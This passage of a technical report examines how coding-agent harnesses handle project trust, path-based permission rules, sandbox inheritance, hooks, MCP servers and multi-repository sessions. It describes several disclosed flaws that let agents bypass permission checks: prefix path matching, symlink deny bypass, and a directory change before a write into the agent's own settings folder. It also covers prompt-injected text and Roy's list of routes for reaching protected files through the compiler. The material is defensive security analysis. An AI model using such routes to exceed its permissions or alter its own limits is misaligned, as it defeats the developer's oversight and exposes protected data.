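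Claude Code applies trust more narrowly. If a user trusts a folder that is not itself a repository, that trust extends to ordinary subfolders but not to repositories inside them, and it does not activate a subfolder's own allow rules. If a session starts directly in the home folder, Anthropic says Claude Code keeps the trust decision only until the session ends, and no setting makes it permanent.

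A project's contents can also change after the user has decided to trust it. Claude Code records trust by the repository's location and reloads most settings when their files change. A colleague could therefore add a broad allow rule to `shop`, and once the developer downloaded the update, the rule would take effect under the earlier trust decision. Saltzer's warning about saved access decisions also applies to trust. Mistral tells users to review a project's configuration again whenever it changes, but this only works if they notice the change.

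Codex handles hooks more strictly. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, the user approves a hook's exact definition, and Codex stores a hash of it, a short fingerprint calculated from the contents. If the definition changes, the hash no longer matches, and Codex skips the hook until the user reviews it. This check suits hooks because they rarely change and can run commands without a request from the model. Applying it to a whole project would be impractical, because trust would lapse whenever the agent edited a file.

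Products also differ when a session reaches a new folder. If a user moves a Claude Code session into a project they have not worked in before, Claude Code shows the trust prompt again and lists the allow rules, extra folders, hooks and helper commands that the new settings would activate. Before version 2.1.246, the prompt did not include this list. If the user refuses, the session stays where it is. Visual Studio Code also shows a prompt before adding an untrusted folder to a trusted workspace, and if the user refuses, the entire workspace goes into Restricted Mode. When a user adds folders at launch, Vibe Code loads their project configuration without a prompt, so Mistral advises adding only trusted folders.

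Sometimes one program relies on a trust decision that the user made in another. When Gemini CLI is connected to a code editor, it checks whether the folder is trusted in the editor, and the editor's setting overrides Gemini CLI's own records. This avoids a second prompt, but a developer who trusted a folder in the editor so that a code checker could run may not have considered what an agent could do there.

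Nobody is there to answer a prompt during an automated run. If trust checks are on and the folder is untrusted, Gemini CLI stops with an error unless the person who set up the run has told it to skip the check. Vibe Code ignores the project's configuration unless the user has granted temporary trust in advance. Claude Code shows no dialog and ignores the project's allow rules, but it can still use other content from the repository, potentially including hooks. Anthropic advises people to decide what a repository may run before they start an automated Claude Code run on code they did not write.

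### Do people accept trust prompts by habit?

Even a well-timed prompt does little if people accept it automatically. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which concern individual actions. That figure does not cover trust dialogs, which appear far less often and so give users less chance to form a habit of accepting them. A high approval rate for trust dialogs would not necessarily show that people accept them automatically, because most of the projects developers open may well be safe.

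Developers also have reason to accept quickly because they have usually opened the project to work on it, and refusing gets in the way. In Visual Studio Code, a refusal turns agents off in that folder. Gemini CLI and Vibe Code can continue without the project's configuration, so a user who refuses loses less.

Many users may also not realize that trusting a project can allow code to run, as well as letting the agent read the files. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) examined code that can run after a user trusts a project but before they type their first request to the agent. In its example, someone asks a developer to copy a repository and open it in a coding agent, perhaps as a job-interview exercise or to fix a bug.

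More informative dialogs may help. Claude Code lists the rules and folders that a project would add. Gemini CLI also lists hooks, commands and tool servers, and flags settings that approve tools automatically or disable the sandbox. Vibe Code lists the relevant files but does not analyse them. To produce these lists, a harness must read some of the project's files before the user trusts the project. This is safe only if the harness displays what it finds without acting on it, and Claude Code failed to keep the two separate in CVE-2026-33068.

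Microsoft instead lets people open a folder before deciding whether to trust it. According to GitHub (2026), the June 2026 releases of Visual Studio Code let people browse a new folder safely and trust it when they are ready. By default, a banner now replaces the dialog that appeared on opening a folder. People who only want to read the code never have to decide, which removes many unnecessary prompts. Those who want to use an agent must still trust the folder, and they make that decision when they are keen to start.

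Because people may accept trust dialogs out of habit, acceptance does not prove that they have inspected a project. But habit does not explain the three flaws, which also exposed careful users. Claude Code showed users no trust dialog in CVE-2026-33068 or CVE-2026-40068, and the Codex flaw was in how the program set up its sandbox. For people who accept without checking, the more useful protections are those that acceptance cannot remove, such as Codex's restriction that prevents any repository from redirecting the user's credentials.

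## When does a rule about a path fail to cover the file?

Even with the right project boundary, a harness still has to work out whether each file the agent requests is inside it. The agent's request and the permission rule both contain paths, which are only text. The operating system opens whatever file the requested path leads to, so a rule protects a file only if the harness resolves the path to the same file.

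### From a written path to a file

The Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)* describes how Linux finds the file that a path refers to. A path that begins with a slash, such as `/home/dev/shop/src/prices.py`, is absolute, and Linux normally starts from the top of the file system. Any other path is relative, and Linux usually starts from the requesting program's working directory. A program inherits its working directory from the program that started it and can change it later. The harness, the shell and the test program can therefore have different working directories, and the same relative path can refer to a different file for each of them.

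Linux then follows the path one name at a time. For `src/prices.py`, it finds `src` in the starting folder, moves into it and looks for `prices.py` there. Two dots stand for the parent folder, so `../infra` leads from `shop` to the `infra` project next to it.

If a name is a symbolic link, Linux follows the link before it goes on to the next name. Links can lead to other links, and Linux returns an error after following 40 in one path. The last name in a path may not exist yet, because the program may be about to create the file. If it is a link, some operations act on the link itself instead of the file it points to.

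A program can simplify a path as text by deleting each `..` along with the name before it, but this can give the wrong answer if that name is a link. Suppose `shop/common` is a link to `infra/modules`, and an agent working in `shop` opens `common/../settings.py`. Simplified as text, the path leads to `shop/settings.py`. Linux follows the link first and then goes up one folder from `infra/modules`, so it opens `infra/settings.py`. Neil (2025) points out in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, a post about the programming language Go, that Windows removes each `..` before following links. A harness that runs on both systems has to follow the rules of whichever one it is on.

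### What a sound check compares

UT Austin's course slides *Permissions and sandboxing* present a three-step check. The program joins the requested path to the allowed folder, resolves the result to its canonical path, and tests whether that path lies beneath the canonical path of the allowed folder. In the example, the allowed folder is `/repo`, and the agent requests `exports/latest` inside it. That entry is a link to `/private/payroll`, which is outside the allowed folder, so the program refuses the request.

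The last step has to compare whole names. Let the canonical path of the allowed folder consist of the names r₁, …, rₘ, and that of the requested file consist of t₁, …, tₙ. The file is inside the folder if

n ≥ m, and tᵢ = rᵢ for every i from 1 to m.

The names in `/home/dev/shop` are `home`, `dev` and `shop`. The path of the store's price file begins with the same three names, so it passes. The path of a file in `infra` has a different third name, so it fails.

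Claude Code versions before 0.2.111 used a weaker comparison that checked whether one path began with the same characters as the other, according to CVE's *Claude Code Research Preview has a Path Restriction Bypass* (2025), the public record of CVE-2025-54794. Matching characters don't show that one folder is inside another. The path of `shop-checkout`, the second worktree in the earlier example, begins with the path of `shop`, but the folder is beside `shop`, not inside it.

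As a result, Claude Code could reach files outside the working directory. To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed a suitably named folder, or a way to create one, and had to get untrusted text into the agent's conversation. Anthropic fixed it in version 0.2.111. Most users received the fix through automatic updates, and Anthropic has since forced all versions before 1.0.24 to update. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025) credits Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate with the report.

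A sound check must resolve the paths to canonical form and compare whole names. The public record contrasts prefix matching with "canonical path comparison", but resolving the paths would not have been enough. `/home/dev/shop-checkout` has no dots or links to resolve, and it still begins with the same characters as `/home/dev/shop`, so a prefix match would treat it as part of that directory.

### Where a rule starts

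A path in a permission rule also needs a starting point, or anchor. In its May 2026 documentation, Anthropic lists four kinds of path pattern, which start from the filesystem root, the home folder, the project root and the current directory.

Suppose `shop` and `infra` each contain a `.env` file, where developers often keep passwords and keys. The developer starts Claude Code in `shop` and wants to stop it from reading `.env` files. The table applies the May 2026 rules to four ways of writing this restriction, where `**` stands for any number of folders.

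| Deny rule | Where the path starts | `shop/.env` | `infra/.env` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Read(.env)` | Current directory | Blocked | Not covered |
| `Read(/.env)` | Project root | Blocked | Not covered |
| `Read(~/shop/.env)` | Home folder | Blocked | Not covered |
| `Read(//**/.env)` | Filesystem root | Blocked | Blocked |

`Read(.env)` covers files named `.env` in `shop` and its subfolders, but not in a parent folder or another project, even though it looks like it covers every file with that name. Whether the agent can read `infra/.env` depends on the developer's other rules and the permission mode. Claude Code gives no warning, because the rule is valid and works as documented.

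On Linux and macOS, an absolute path starts with one slash, but in a Claude Code rule it must start with two. If a developer pastes the full path of a secrets file into a rule without adding a second slash at the start, the rule applies to a different location, where there is probably no such file.

The meaning of a single slash at the start of a path also changed during 2026. By October, according to Anthropic, the folder the path started from depended on which settings file contained the rule. In a developer's personal settings for all projects, a rule against reading `/secrets/**` protects the `secrets` folder inside Claude Code's own settings folder, but no `secrets` folder in any project. Anthropic advises starting a personal rule from the home folder or the filesystem root if it should apply in every project.

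In a developer's personal settings for one project, by contrast, a rule with a single slash starts from the session's primary working directory, according to Anthropic, even though Claude Code usually keeps the settings file at the root of the repository. If the developer starts one session in `shop` and another in `shop/src`, a rule for `/config` refers to `shop/config` in the first and `shop/src/config` in the second. This flexibility is useful for worktrees because a shared rule that allows edits under `/src` applies to the `src` folder of `shop-checkout` when a session runs there, so the two agents can each edit their own copy.

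Claude Code also applies some patterns more broadly in deny rules than in allow rules. A rule that allows edits in `src/**` covers only the `src` folder directly under the current directory, while a rule that denies reading `secrets/**` covers any folder called `secrets` at any depth below the current directory. A developer who misjudges how deep a folder lies is therefore more likely to give the agent too little access than too much.

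The broadest deny rule can also block harmless files that an agent may have good reason to read, such as the sample file many projects include to show which settings are needed. Claude Code lets users write exceptions to deny rules, but exceptions don't work on rules that start from the filesystem root, the home folder or a single slash. A developer who blocks a pattern across the whole computer therefore has to use narrower rules instead if one file needs to be exempt.

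OpenCode, another coding agent, matches paths differently. According to its permissions documentation (October 2026), OpenCode compares rules with relative paths for files inside the project and canonical absolute paths for files outside it. An asterisk matches any text, including slashes. By default, OpenCode asks before reading anything that matches `*.env`, which includes both `infra/.env` and `shop/.env`. But a rule for `secrets/*` covers only the `secrets` folder at the top of the current location. The default rules also allow reads and edits outside the project without a prompt, so a developer who wants to restrict access there has to add a rule for outside folders.

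A rule with the right path can still fail to cover a file because it names the wrong tool. Claude Code checks paths only against its `Read` and `Edit` rules. It accepts a path rule for the `Write` tool but never matches an edit against it. A `.claudeignore` file also has no effect, though a developer might expect it to work like `.gitignore`.

In other cases, the request doesn't include the protected file's path. A search through a whole folder reads every file there without naming any of them, and Anthropic says `Read` deny rules do not cover shell commands that search this way. The rules also do not cover files that a script opens itself. The sandbox is meant to restrict those.

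### Links in allow and deny rules

A link gives the harness two paths to consider, the one in the request and the one it resolves to. Claude Code checks both, but combines the answers differently for the two kinds of rule. Let p be the requested path and r the path of the file it resolves to. Then

- an allow rule applies if it matches p **and** r;
- a deny rule applies if it matches p **or** r.

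Claude Code applies an allow rule only if it matches both a link and the file it points to, but it applies a deny rule if either one matches. Suppose `shop` contains a link called `settings` that points to `infra/.env`. A rule that allows reading everything in `shop` matches the link but not the file, so it does not apply. A rule that denies reading `infra/.env` matches the file, so Claude Code blocks the request even though the agent asked for something in `shop`. Developers will occasionally get an unnecessary prompt for a harmless link.

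In versions of Claude Code before 2.1.7, the agent could read a denied file through a symbolic link, according to CVE's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026). It was a mistake to assume that a rule denying one path to a file would block every path to it.

The path in a rule can pass through a link too. On macOS, `/etc`, a folder of system settings, is a link to `/private/etc`. Until version 2.1.268, a deny rule written for `/etc` did not apply when the agent requested a file by its real path. Anthropic's fix applies the rule to both locations on macOS and Linux. The request in this case already used the real path, but the rule used the link, which is why UT Austin's check resolves links in the path of the allowed folder as well as the requested file.

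Writing through a link needs more care because the agent may change a file the developer did not expect. If the path being edited is itself a link, Claude Code's editing tools refuse and direct the agent to the real file. If a folder in the path is a link that leads outside the working directories, Claude Code does not approve the edit automatically. Even in auto mode, it asks the user rather than the classifier, unless an allow rule covers the edit. The prompt names the real destination, which helps when a familiar name leads to an unfamiliar file.

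When Claude Code cannot resolve a path, for example because links form a loop, its file tools refuse the operation. When they open an approved file, they also check that the path still resolves to the same place, which leaves less time for the path to change unnoticed between approval and use.

### When a command changes directory first

A shell command can contain several steps, and an early step can change which file a later path refers to. If the first step moves to another folder and the second writes to a relative path, the harness has to resolve that path from the new folder. If it checked the second step alone, it would resolve the path from the wrong folder.

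Claude Code did not properly account for an earlier change of directory when it judged whether a write was allowed, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-25722 Detail* (2026). The agent could therefore create or alter files in protected folders, where writing normally requires the user's confirmation, without getting it. These folders include `.claude`, which holds Claude Code's settings for the project. To exploit the flaw reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted text into the agent's conversation. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.57.

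This flaw is more serious than a misplaced edit to source code because the `.claude` folder holds settings that include permission rules and hooks. An agent that can write there unnoticed may be able to change its own limits.

By October 2026, Claude Code treated a move within the working directories as harmless by itself. But it prompted the user if a command changed directory and then sent output to a file, and Claude Code couldn't determine which folder the file name referred to. It also prompted if a command moved to a different folder and then ran Git, since Git may run hooks it finds there. The May version always prompted for a move followed by Git, even if the command "moved" to the folder the agent was already in. Anthropic has since dropped the prompt for that case, which should mean fewer prompts that people have no reason to read.

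Claude Code asks for permission when it cannot fully parse a command, and always asks when a command is longer than 10,000 characters. OpenCode tries to infer which folders a shell command will use, but describes this as "best-effort".

Such checks depend on the harness parsing a command the same way the shell does. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested eight coding agents and found that in every one, the shell could do something different from what the harness had approved. Li proposes having one program both check and run the command, but this approach is still limited by directory changes that carry over to later commands.

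### Opening files beneath a folder

Operating systems let a program avoid comparing paths. The program opens a folder once and receives a file descriptor for it, often called a directory handle. It then asks the system to open a file beneath that folder. The system keeps the lookup inside the folder, so the program does not have to predict where the path will lead.

This idea is central to Capsicum, a system that adds capabilities to Unix. The 2010 paper *Capsicum*, by Watson, Anderson and colleagues, describes a "capability mode" that a program can enter but never leave, and that every program it starts inherits. In this mode, a program can open files only beneath folders for which it holds a capability, not by absolute path or relative to the working directory. As in Dennis and Van Horn's design, it can pass another program a capability with the same rights as its own or fewer.

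Capsicum, as Watson and colleagues described it, also refuses any path that contains two dots (".."), even one that would stay inside the folder. They explain that stopping a program from going up past the top folder is not enough, because two cooperating programs could move folders around during a lookup so that the check would fail to detect that they had left. They considered more sophisticated defences but judged them riskier, and accepted some loss of flexibility.

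Linux has had a system call named `openat2` since release 5.6. According to the Linux man-pages entry *openat2(2)*, its main purpose is to let a trusted program restrict how the system resolves untrusted paths. A harness that opens files for a model is one such program. With one option, Linux refuses any path that leaves the chosen folder at any point, whether through `..` or a link. With another, it treats the folder as the top of the file system, so even an absolute path leads somewhere inside it. If folders move during a lookup and Linux cannot be sure that `..` stayed inside the chosen folder, the call fails and the program can try again.

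Even operating-system developers have found this hard to get right. FreeBSD, another Unix-like system, had an earlier option for the same purpose, but a bug made it "effectively insecure", according to the Linux man-pages. FreeBSD 13 replaced that option with one based on the Linux design.

Programmers don't always have to use these calls directly. Since version 1.24, Go has included the `os.Root` type, which opens a folder and allows operations only within it. On Unix systems it tracks the folder itself, so if someone renames `shop` during a session, it still refers to the same project. Neil recommends it wherever a program would otherwise join a fixed folder to an externally supplied file name, though the protection is weaker on some platforms.

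Directory handles leave several problems unsolved. One is mount points, folders where the system attaches another file system or another part of the same one. A path that appears to stay inside `shop` can pass through a mount point to files stored elsewhere. Linux refuses such paths only if the program sets a separate option, and using that option everywhere can break working systems, according to the Linux manual. `os.Root` allows them because, Neil explains, an ordinary user can create symbolic links but needs administrator rights to create this kind of mount. According to Go's source comments, `os.Root` also does not block device files or the special files through which Linux exposes information about running programs.

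A handle also restricts only the programs that use it. If the harness opens files through a handle on `shop` but starts an ordinary shell for other commands, the shell looks up paths in the usual way. Capsicum avoids this because programs inherit capability mode, but developers have to adapt software to run in it. Watson and colleagues needed about ten lines of code for a network-monitoring tool and about 100 for the Chromium browser. A coding agent may run any compiler or test program a project uses, so adapting all of them would be a much larger task.

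A handle also doesn't distinguish between the files inside a folder. `shop/.env` is inside `shop`, so an agent with a handle that permits reading the project can read the secrets file too. The developer still has to add a deny rule for that file or keep it elsewhere.

Finally, a directory handle does not restrict who chooses the folder. It would not have prevented the Codex flaw described earlier, because the harness would have opened the folder that the model chose.

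## Which limits carry over to the programs an agent starts?

When the agent in `shop` runs the store's tests, a single request to the harness can start many programs, such as a compiler, a small database and scripts that other people wrote. A permission rule applies to the request before anything runs, while a sandbox applies to the running process and every process descended from it.

The operating system enforces the sandbox while the command runs. Anthropic says the sandbox holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

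Suppose the developer has denied reading `infra/.env`, and one of the store's tests opens that file. The deny rule alone does not stop the test from reading it. According to Anthropic, if the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds the paths in permission rules to the sandbox's settings, and the operating system then blocks the read. The same rule can therefore restrict subprocesses on one developer's computer but not on another's.

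Developers may not notice that the sandbox is missing. If a required package is absent or the system is unsupported, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox, though a setting makes it exit instead. Codex is stricter on macOS, where it refuses to run a command if the system's sandbox cannot enforce the chosen policy, according to OpenAI (July 2026).

### How the operating system passes a limit on

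Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt, a framework built into macOS, and bubblewrap, a sandboxing tool for Linux. With Seatbelt, the harness starts a command under a profile that lists what the command can do. The kernel, the core of the operating system, checks the command's operations against that profile. Any program the command starts runs under the same profile.

Bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the file system, in which some folders are read-only and others may be missing. Programs that the command starts have the same view. On Linux, Claude Code also blocks the command's network access except through a proxy that the harness runs outside the sandbox. Codex adds seccomp, a Linux feature that filters the requests a process can make to the kernel. On systems that restrict its usual method, Codex can fall back on Landlock, another Linux feature.

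Landlock lets an ordinary program restrict itself without an administrator's help. Salaün (2025), in *Landlock*, gives its goal as restricting "ambient rights", such as access to the whole file system. Each set of restrictions forms a layer. A new process inherits its parent's layers and can add its own, and Landlock allows an action only if every layer allows it. If the parent can perform the actions in a set P, and the child adds a layer that allows the actions in a set R, the child can perform only those in

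P ∩ R.

This set can never be larger than P, so the kernel guarantees the attenuation that Dennis and Van Horn wanted for capabilities, even though programs still open files by name.

Landlock also guards against one kind of confused deputy. *Landlock LSM* (Salaün, 2026) explains that the kernel fixes a sandboxed program's rights to a file when the program opens it. If the program passes the open file to a program outside the sandbox, the same limits apply there. A sandboxed program that cannot shorten a file therefore can't get around that limit by handing the open file to a program with more rights.

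Sandboxes differ in how they handle files that appear after they start. Anthropic also offers a sandbox runtime, which can run a whole program inside Seatbelt or bubblewrap and forbids changes to a repository's Git hooks, the scripts that Git runs automatically. On macOS, the runtime checks each write as it happens, but on Linux it lists the forbidden paths only once, at launch. If the agent copies another repository into `shop` during the session, the new repository's hooks are therefore protected only on macOS.

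### Where inheritance stops

A program inherits the sandbox of the program that started it, so the sandbox does not restrict a service that was already running. Anthropic warns that letting sandboxed commands contact Docker, a service that runs software in containers, effectively gives them access to the whole computer. Docker would carry out their requests with its own rights, which makes it a confused deputy. Codex blocks access to local services by default, but a user can allow specific ones.

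The limit also ends when the process exits. A sandboxed command can change a build script in `shop`, and the developer may later run that script from their own terminal with full rights. For this reason, OpenAI advises users to treat changes to scripts and build steps as sensitive.

Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to the files that Claude Code loads its own settings and code from, even in folders where commands can otherwise write. Without this protection, a command could add a hook that runs outside the sandbox. No allow rule lifts the protection, but it cannot cover every script in a project, because the agent's job often includes editing scripts.

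Some tools do not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so users can also list commands to run outside it with their own full access. If the list includes a script in the project, the agent can edit the script and then run it without the sandbox. Anthropic recommends giving the sandbox access to another folder or network address instead, when that is enough to make the tool work.

An ordinary allow rule can also let a command run outside the sandbox. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may ask to retry it outside, and an allow rule that matches the command also approves the retry. A developer who permanently approved the store's tests to avoid prompts may not have realised that the rule also lets the tests run without a sandbox. Users can turn off these retries.

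### Hooks and tool servers

Hooks do more than check tool calls. Anthropic defines them as commands, web requests, tool calls, prompts or subagents that Claude Code runs automatically at set points, such as the start of a session or the end of an edit. A team might use one to format each file after the agent changes it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting a harness to separate programs, called servers, that offer it tools and data. One server might search a database and another might read files. Servers can run on the developer's computer or elsewhere.

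The harness starts command hooks and local MCP servers, so they are not descendants of the agent's sandboxed shell. In Claude Code, they run with the user's full access. Codex's permission profiles do not cover MCP servers either, and OpenAI says the servers have their own controls. The table shows what each layer covers in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation.

| What acts | Permission rules | Command sandbox |
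|---|---|---|
| A built-in file tool | Check the requested path | Does not apply |
| A shell command | Check its text before it runs | Limits its files and network |
| A program that the command starts | Do not check it separately | Limits its files and network |
| A hook that runs a command | Do not check it | Does not apply |
| A local MCP server | Check the agent's call to a tool | Does not apply |

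Rules are coarser for MCP tools than for built-in ones. A rule in a Claude Code settings file can name a server's tool but not the tool's arguments. The developer can allow or deny a server's file-reading tool, but can't use such a rule to allow reading only in `shop`.

Claude Code runs hooks in the current directory, so a relative path in a hook can point to different files as the session moves. Anthropic provides a variable that holds the project root, which hooks can use instead. But if the developer moves a session from `shop` to `infra`, the variable still holds the root where the session started, so a hook from `infra` that uses it to find its own files would look in `shop`.

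Running all of Claude Code inside the sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine closes most of these gaps, because the file tools, hooks and local servers are then inside the boundary too. But Claude Code still needs to write to its own configuration folder, where some files can hold hooks or permission rules. A session that can change those files can leave behind hooks or rules that take effect outside the sandbox at the next launch, so Anthropic tells users of the runtime to block writes to those files.

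### Telling a server which folders are in scope

MCP has a feature called roots, which lets a harness send a server a list of the folders that matter. In the running example, the harness could send a file server the address of `shop`. The current version of the protocol, dated 28 July 2026, does not require the server to stay in that folder. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026) describes roots as "informational guidance rather than an access-control mechanism". The protocol says that servers "should" respect roots, which makes this a recommendation, because it uses "must" for requirements. A server that opened `infra/.env` would go against the recommendation without breaking a requirement.

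The July version also deprecates roots and advises developers not to adopt them in new software, though they will remain in the protocol for at least twelve months. The reasons given in the proposal on the Model Context Protocol site include low adoption and the fact that servers can ignore roots. A draft of the protocol from late November 2026 keeps the same wording.

Model Context Protocol's *Provide roots*, a guide for programmers, says that the feature has no replacement and that developers should instead give a server its paths directly, for example in a tool's arguments or in the server's configuration. The model writes a tool's arguments, so a path there is only a request, much like the file name that the Tymshare user gave to the compiler. The configuration protects better because whoever sets up the server writes it, and the model cannot change the folder from one call to the next.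 Even then, the server has to enforce the limit on itself unless someone runs it in a sandbox, which Anthropic's runtime can provide for local servers.

### A file the compiler may read and the agent may not

Some limits need to apply differently to an agent and to the programs it starts. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes such a case at the University of Iowa, where Roy uses Claude Code on a program that simulates fluid flow. The agent edits the program, compiles it and uses the compiler's error messages to correct its work.

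Research groups often add their own models of materials and chemical reactions to programs of this kind. These models may be unpublished, or a licence may forbid sharing them. The compiler has to read the files containing them to build the program, but if the agent reads those files, it sends their contents off the computer to the AI model. Roy therefore wanted a rule that let the compiler read the files but let the agent see only the lines quoted in the compiler's error messages.

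None of the four mechanisms for controlling the agent's access to the files could enforce this rule. The container limited the agent to a user account and a set of folders, but the protected files were in the project folder that the build needed. The permission rules matched paths and command text, while the sandbox matched paths. The instruction file could state the full rule but not enforce it. The agent's shell started the compiler, and both programs ran under the same account, so the mechanisms could not distinguish the compiler's reads from the agent's.

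Roy then listed fifteen routes by which the contents of a protected file could reach the agent. The permission rules and the sandbox both covered two of them. The sandbox alone covered seven, mostly because a path limit does not depend on how the agent words a command. The permission rules alone covered one, the built-in file-reading tool. Neither covered the remaining five, in which the agent gets a program to run with its own authority, under a name that the rules already permit.

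These counts describe one configuration, and Roy classified every route without a second rater. Roy tried only two of the fifteen routes, using decoy files, and Claude Code refused both at the first attempt. Trying the others on the real files could have disclosed their contents, and a refusal would have shown only that one form of a command failed. The classification has 60 entries, one for each route and mechanism. Four came directly from the configuration, five from the vendor's documentation and 21 from Roy's reasoning. The other 30 did not vary by route, because the container held all the protected files and the instruction file enforced nothing.

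The study therefore supports the claim that the two layers leave different gaps. It does not show how often an agent would find one. Five routes out of fifteen is not a failure rate, because each route stands for a class of routes. Roy points to similar gaps in other products. GitHub's feature for excluding files from Copilot does not work in Copilot's command-line tool or in its agent mode in code editors, and Cursor acknowledges that its ignore file can't stop an agent's terminal or MCP tools from reaching the files it lists.

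### A deny list that kept growing

Roy also tracked the list of denied commands for five weeks. Throughout that time, the list protected the same two locations, a folder and a single file. Each rule named one command and one location.

| Version of the list | Rules | New command names | Total command names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 14 | | 10 |
| First revision | 488 | 118 | 128 |
| Second revision | 540 | 13 | 141 |
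| Third revision | 556 | 4 | 145 |
| Fourth revision | 586 | 0 | 145 |

The final revision fixed the rules for fifteen commands that were already on the list but were blocked only for the folder, not for the file. The falling number of new names therefore may not mean that the list was nearly complete. The script that generated the rules kept a separate list of commands for each location, and nothing checked that the two lists agreed. Roy now generates the rules from a single inventory, which prevents this mismatch. This change does not cover programs that the build needs, because the rules have to allow them.

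The rules also stopped commands that nobody had meant to forbid. Roy found 64 refusals in seven weeks of ordinary work in June and July 2026. In 54 of them, the agent had combined several commands in one request, and only one contained something a rule blocked. Claude Code refused the whole request, so the harmless commands in it didn't run either.

Most refusals had little to do with the protected files. Roy attributed 28 to limits on where the agent could work and 26 to a block on destructive commands. Five were deliberate tests of a boundary, four involved a protected location and one fitted no category. Four is a minimum, because Roy put each refusal in only one category and checked for protected locations last. The records cover only shell commands, and Roy warns that the counts can't be used to calculate a rate. They do show a practical drawback of judging a request by its text. A later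 section covers how enforced limits affect an agent's work.

### Inherited limits and inherited authority

Inheritance helps when the developer wants the same limit for the agent and everything it starts. If the sandbox blocks `infra`, the compiler and the test program can't open it either, so the agent can't use them to get around the block. In Claude Code, shell commands from subagents also run under the same sandbox settings. A later section covers other questions about subagents' authority.

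A child process also inherits authority. It runs under the same user account and usually receives the same environment variables, which are named values that often include access tokens. A token that the developer gave the agent for publishing code may reach the test program and everything it starts. Claude Code can remove environment variables before it runs a sandboxed command, but the developer has to name each one because Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials.

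Roy's rule requires the compiler to have more access than the agent that starts it. If the compiler inherits the agent's limit on the protected files, the build fails. If the developer exempts the compiler, the agent can start it and read its output, which may contain material from those files. The compiler then becomes a confused deputy, because it uses the access it was given for the build to serve a request that the developer would have refused.

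Roy found this problem even in ActPlane, a 2026 research system that enforces policies across all the processes an agent starts. ActPlane can make access depend on which process started a program. But the compiler inherits the agent's restrictions, so the developer has to exempt it. The agent can then use that exemption by starting the compiler.

Roy argues that to enforce the rule, a system would have to check which program is reading a file when it opens the file. It would also have to prevent that program's children from inheriting the permission, and prevent the agent from gaining it just by starting the compiler. None of the systems Roy surveyed met this last condition. A system would also have to limit what the compiler returned, which a rule about opening files cannot do.

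SELinux, a Linux security feature, can partly meet this need. It can switch a program to a different security category when the program starts, so the compiler need not keep the agent's restrictions. Setting this up requires administrator rights, which Roy assumed an ordinary user would not have. The switch also would not control the compiler's output.

### Putting a trusted broker in between

An ordinary user can get closer to the rule with a trusted broker, a separate program that performs a task for the agent without giving it the underlying access. In Roy's description, the protected files belong to a second user account and are outside the agent's file system. The agent asks the broker to build its code and can specify only which version. The broker follows build instructions that the agent can't edit, then returns a filtered reply.

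The compiler now descends from the broker's process, so it can have access that the agent lacks. The agent cannot choose which file to read or how to run the compiler, so it has much less opportunity to misuse that access than if it started the compiler itself.

The protection then depends on the filter. Error messages can quote lines from the protected files, and the finished program contains numerical values from the models. If the broker reports only whether the build succeeded, little can leak, but the agent loses the messages it needs to correct its edits. Someone other than the agent also has to maintain the build instructions, which is some of the work the agent was meant to do.

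Roy recommends a broker when the protected files are stable and separate from the code that the agent edits. A broker is a poor fit for a project where the protected files are the ones being developed. Roy has not adopted one and still accepts that the build's output may reveal protected content.

A broker works better for credentials, because a program usually needs to use a key but not to know its value. Claude Code can give a sandboxed command a placeholder instead of an access token. When the command sends a request to an address that the user has approved for that token, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real value. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, and Anthropic describes that feature as experimental. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy similarly keeps the user's GitHub token outside the sandbox and issues narrower credentials for use inside.

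Such a proxy can stop a test program from copying a key, but not from misusing it at an approved address. If the developer has approved the service that controls the store's production servers, a sandboxed command could still shut down a server without seeing the key.

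## Which rules apply when an agent works across several repositories?

Suppose the store needs a larger database, and the developer asks the agent in `shop` to change the store's code and the server scripts in `infra` together. The agent now needs access to a second folder, which has its own settings and instructions. Tasks like this are common in big organisations. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works in large codebases* (2026) mentions customers whose systems span dozens of repositories.

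### What an added folder brings with it

Adding a folder to a session can give an agent access to its files and load its settings (including permission rules and hooks) and its written instructions for agents. In Claude Code, these mostly don't happen together. The table shows what happens with each way of bringing `infra` into a session, according to Anthropic's documentation as of version 2.1.292.

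| How the agent reaches `infra` | Access to files | Permission rules and hooks | Written instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of extra folders in a settings file | Yes | No | No |
| A command or launch option that adds the folder | Yes | No | Only if the user sets an environment variable |
| A command that moves the session to `infra` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Starting in the home folder, above both projects | Yes | No | When the agent opens a file in `infra` |

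Once the developer adds `infra`, the agent can read almost everything in it without asking permission. As in `shop`, the session's permission mode determines whether the agent can also edit files without asking.

Adding the folder by command or launch option also loads its skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks. The agent could therefore load an `infra` skill for changing servers without the deny rules that `infra`'s owners wrote for it.

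Moving the session is cleaner, and only the user can do it. Claude Code applies the new folder's rules and hooks immediately, although before version 2.1.246 it waited until the user resumed the session. But environment variables from the old folder's settings stay in effect unless the new folder's settings replace them. If `infra`'s settings put the production database's address in a variable, commands can still use that address after the developer moves the session to `shop`.

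Cloud sessions have the same gap. When a session on Anthropic's servers covers several repositories, it starts in a folder above them. Anthropic says the session then reads two plugin settings from each repository but no permission rules or hooks. Deny rules stored in a repository therefore don't apply in these sessions, though they do in a cloud session with one repository.

### One set of rules for every root

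Codex's permission profiles, which are in beta, define rules separately from the folders they apply to. A profile is a named set of file and network rules, and it can list workspace roots. In its July 2026 documentation, OpenAI says Codex applies the profile's workspace rules inside each listed root as well as the session's own. For example, a profile that blocks access to `.env` files blocks it in every root.

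Lists of roots from different configuration files are combined. In OpenAI's example, an organisation's configuration adds `server` to a profile and a user's configuration adds `mobile-app`. Both folders are then roots whenever that profile is active, although nobody chose the combination.

### The same four files under both designs

Suppose each project has rules that suit it:

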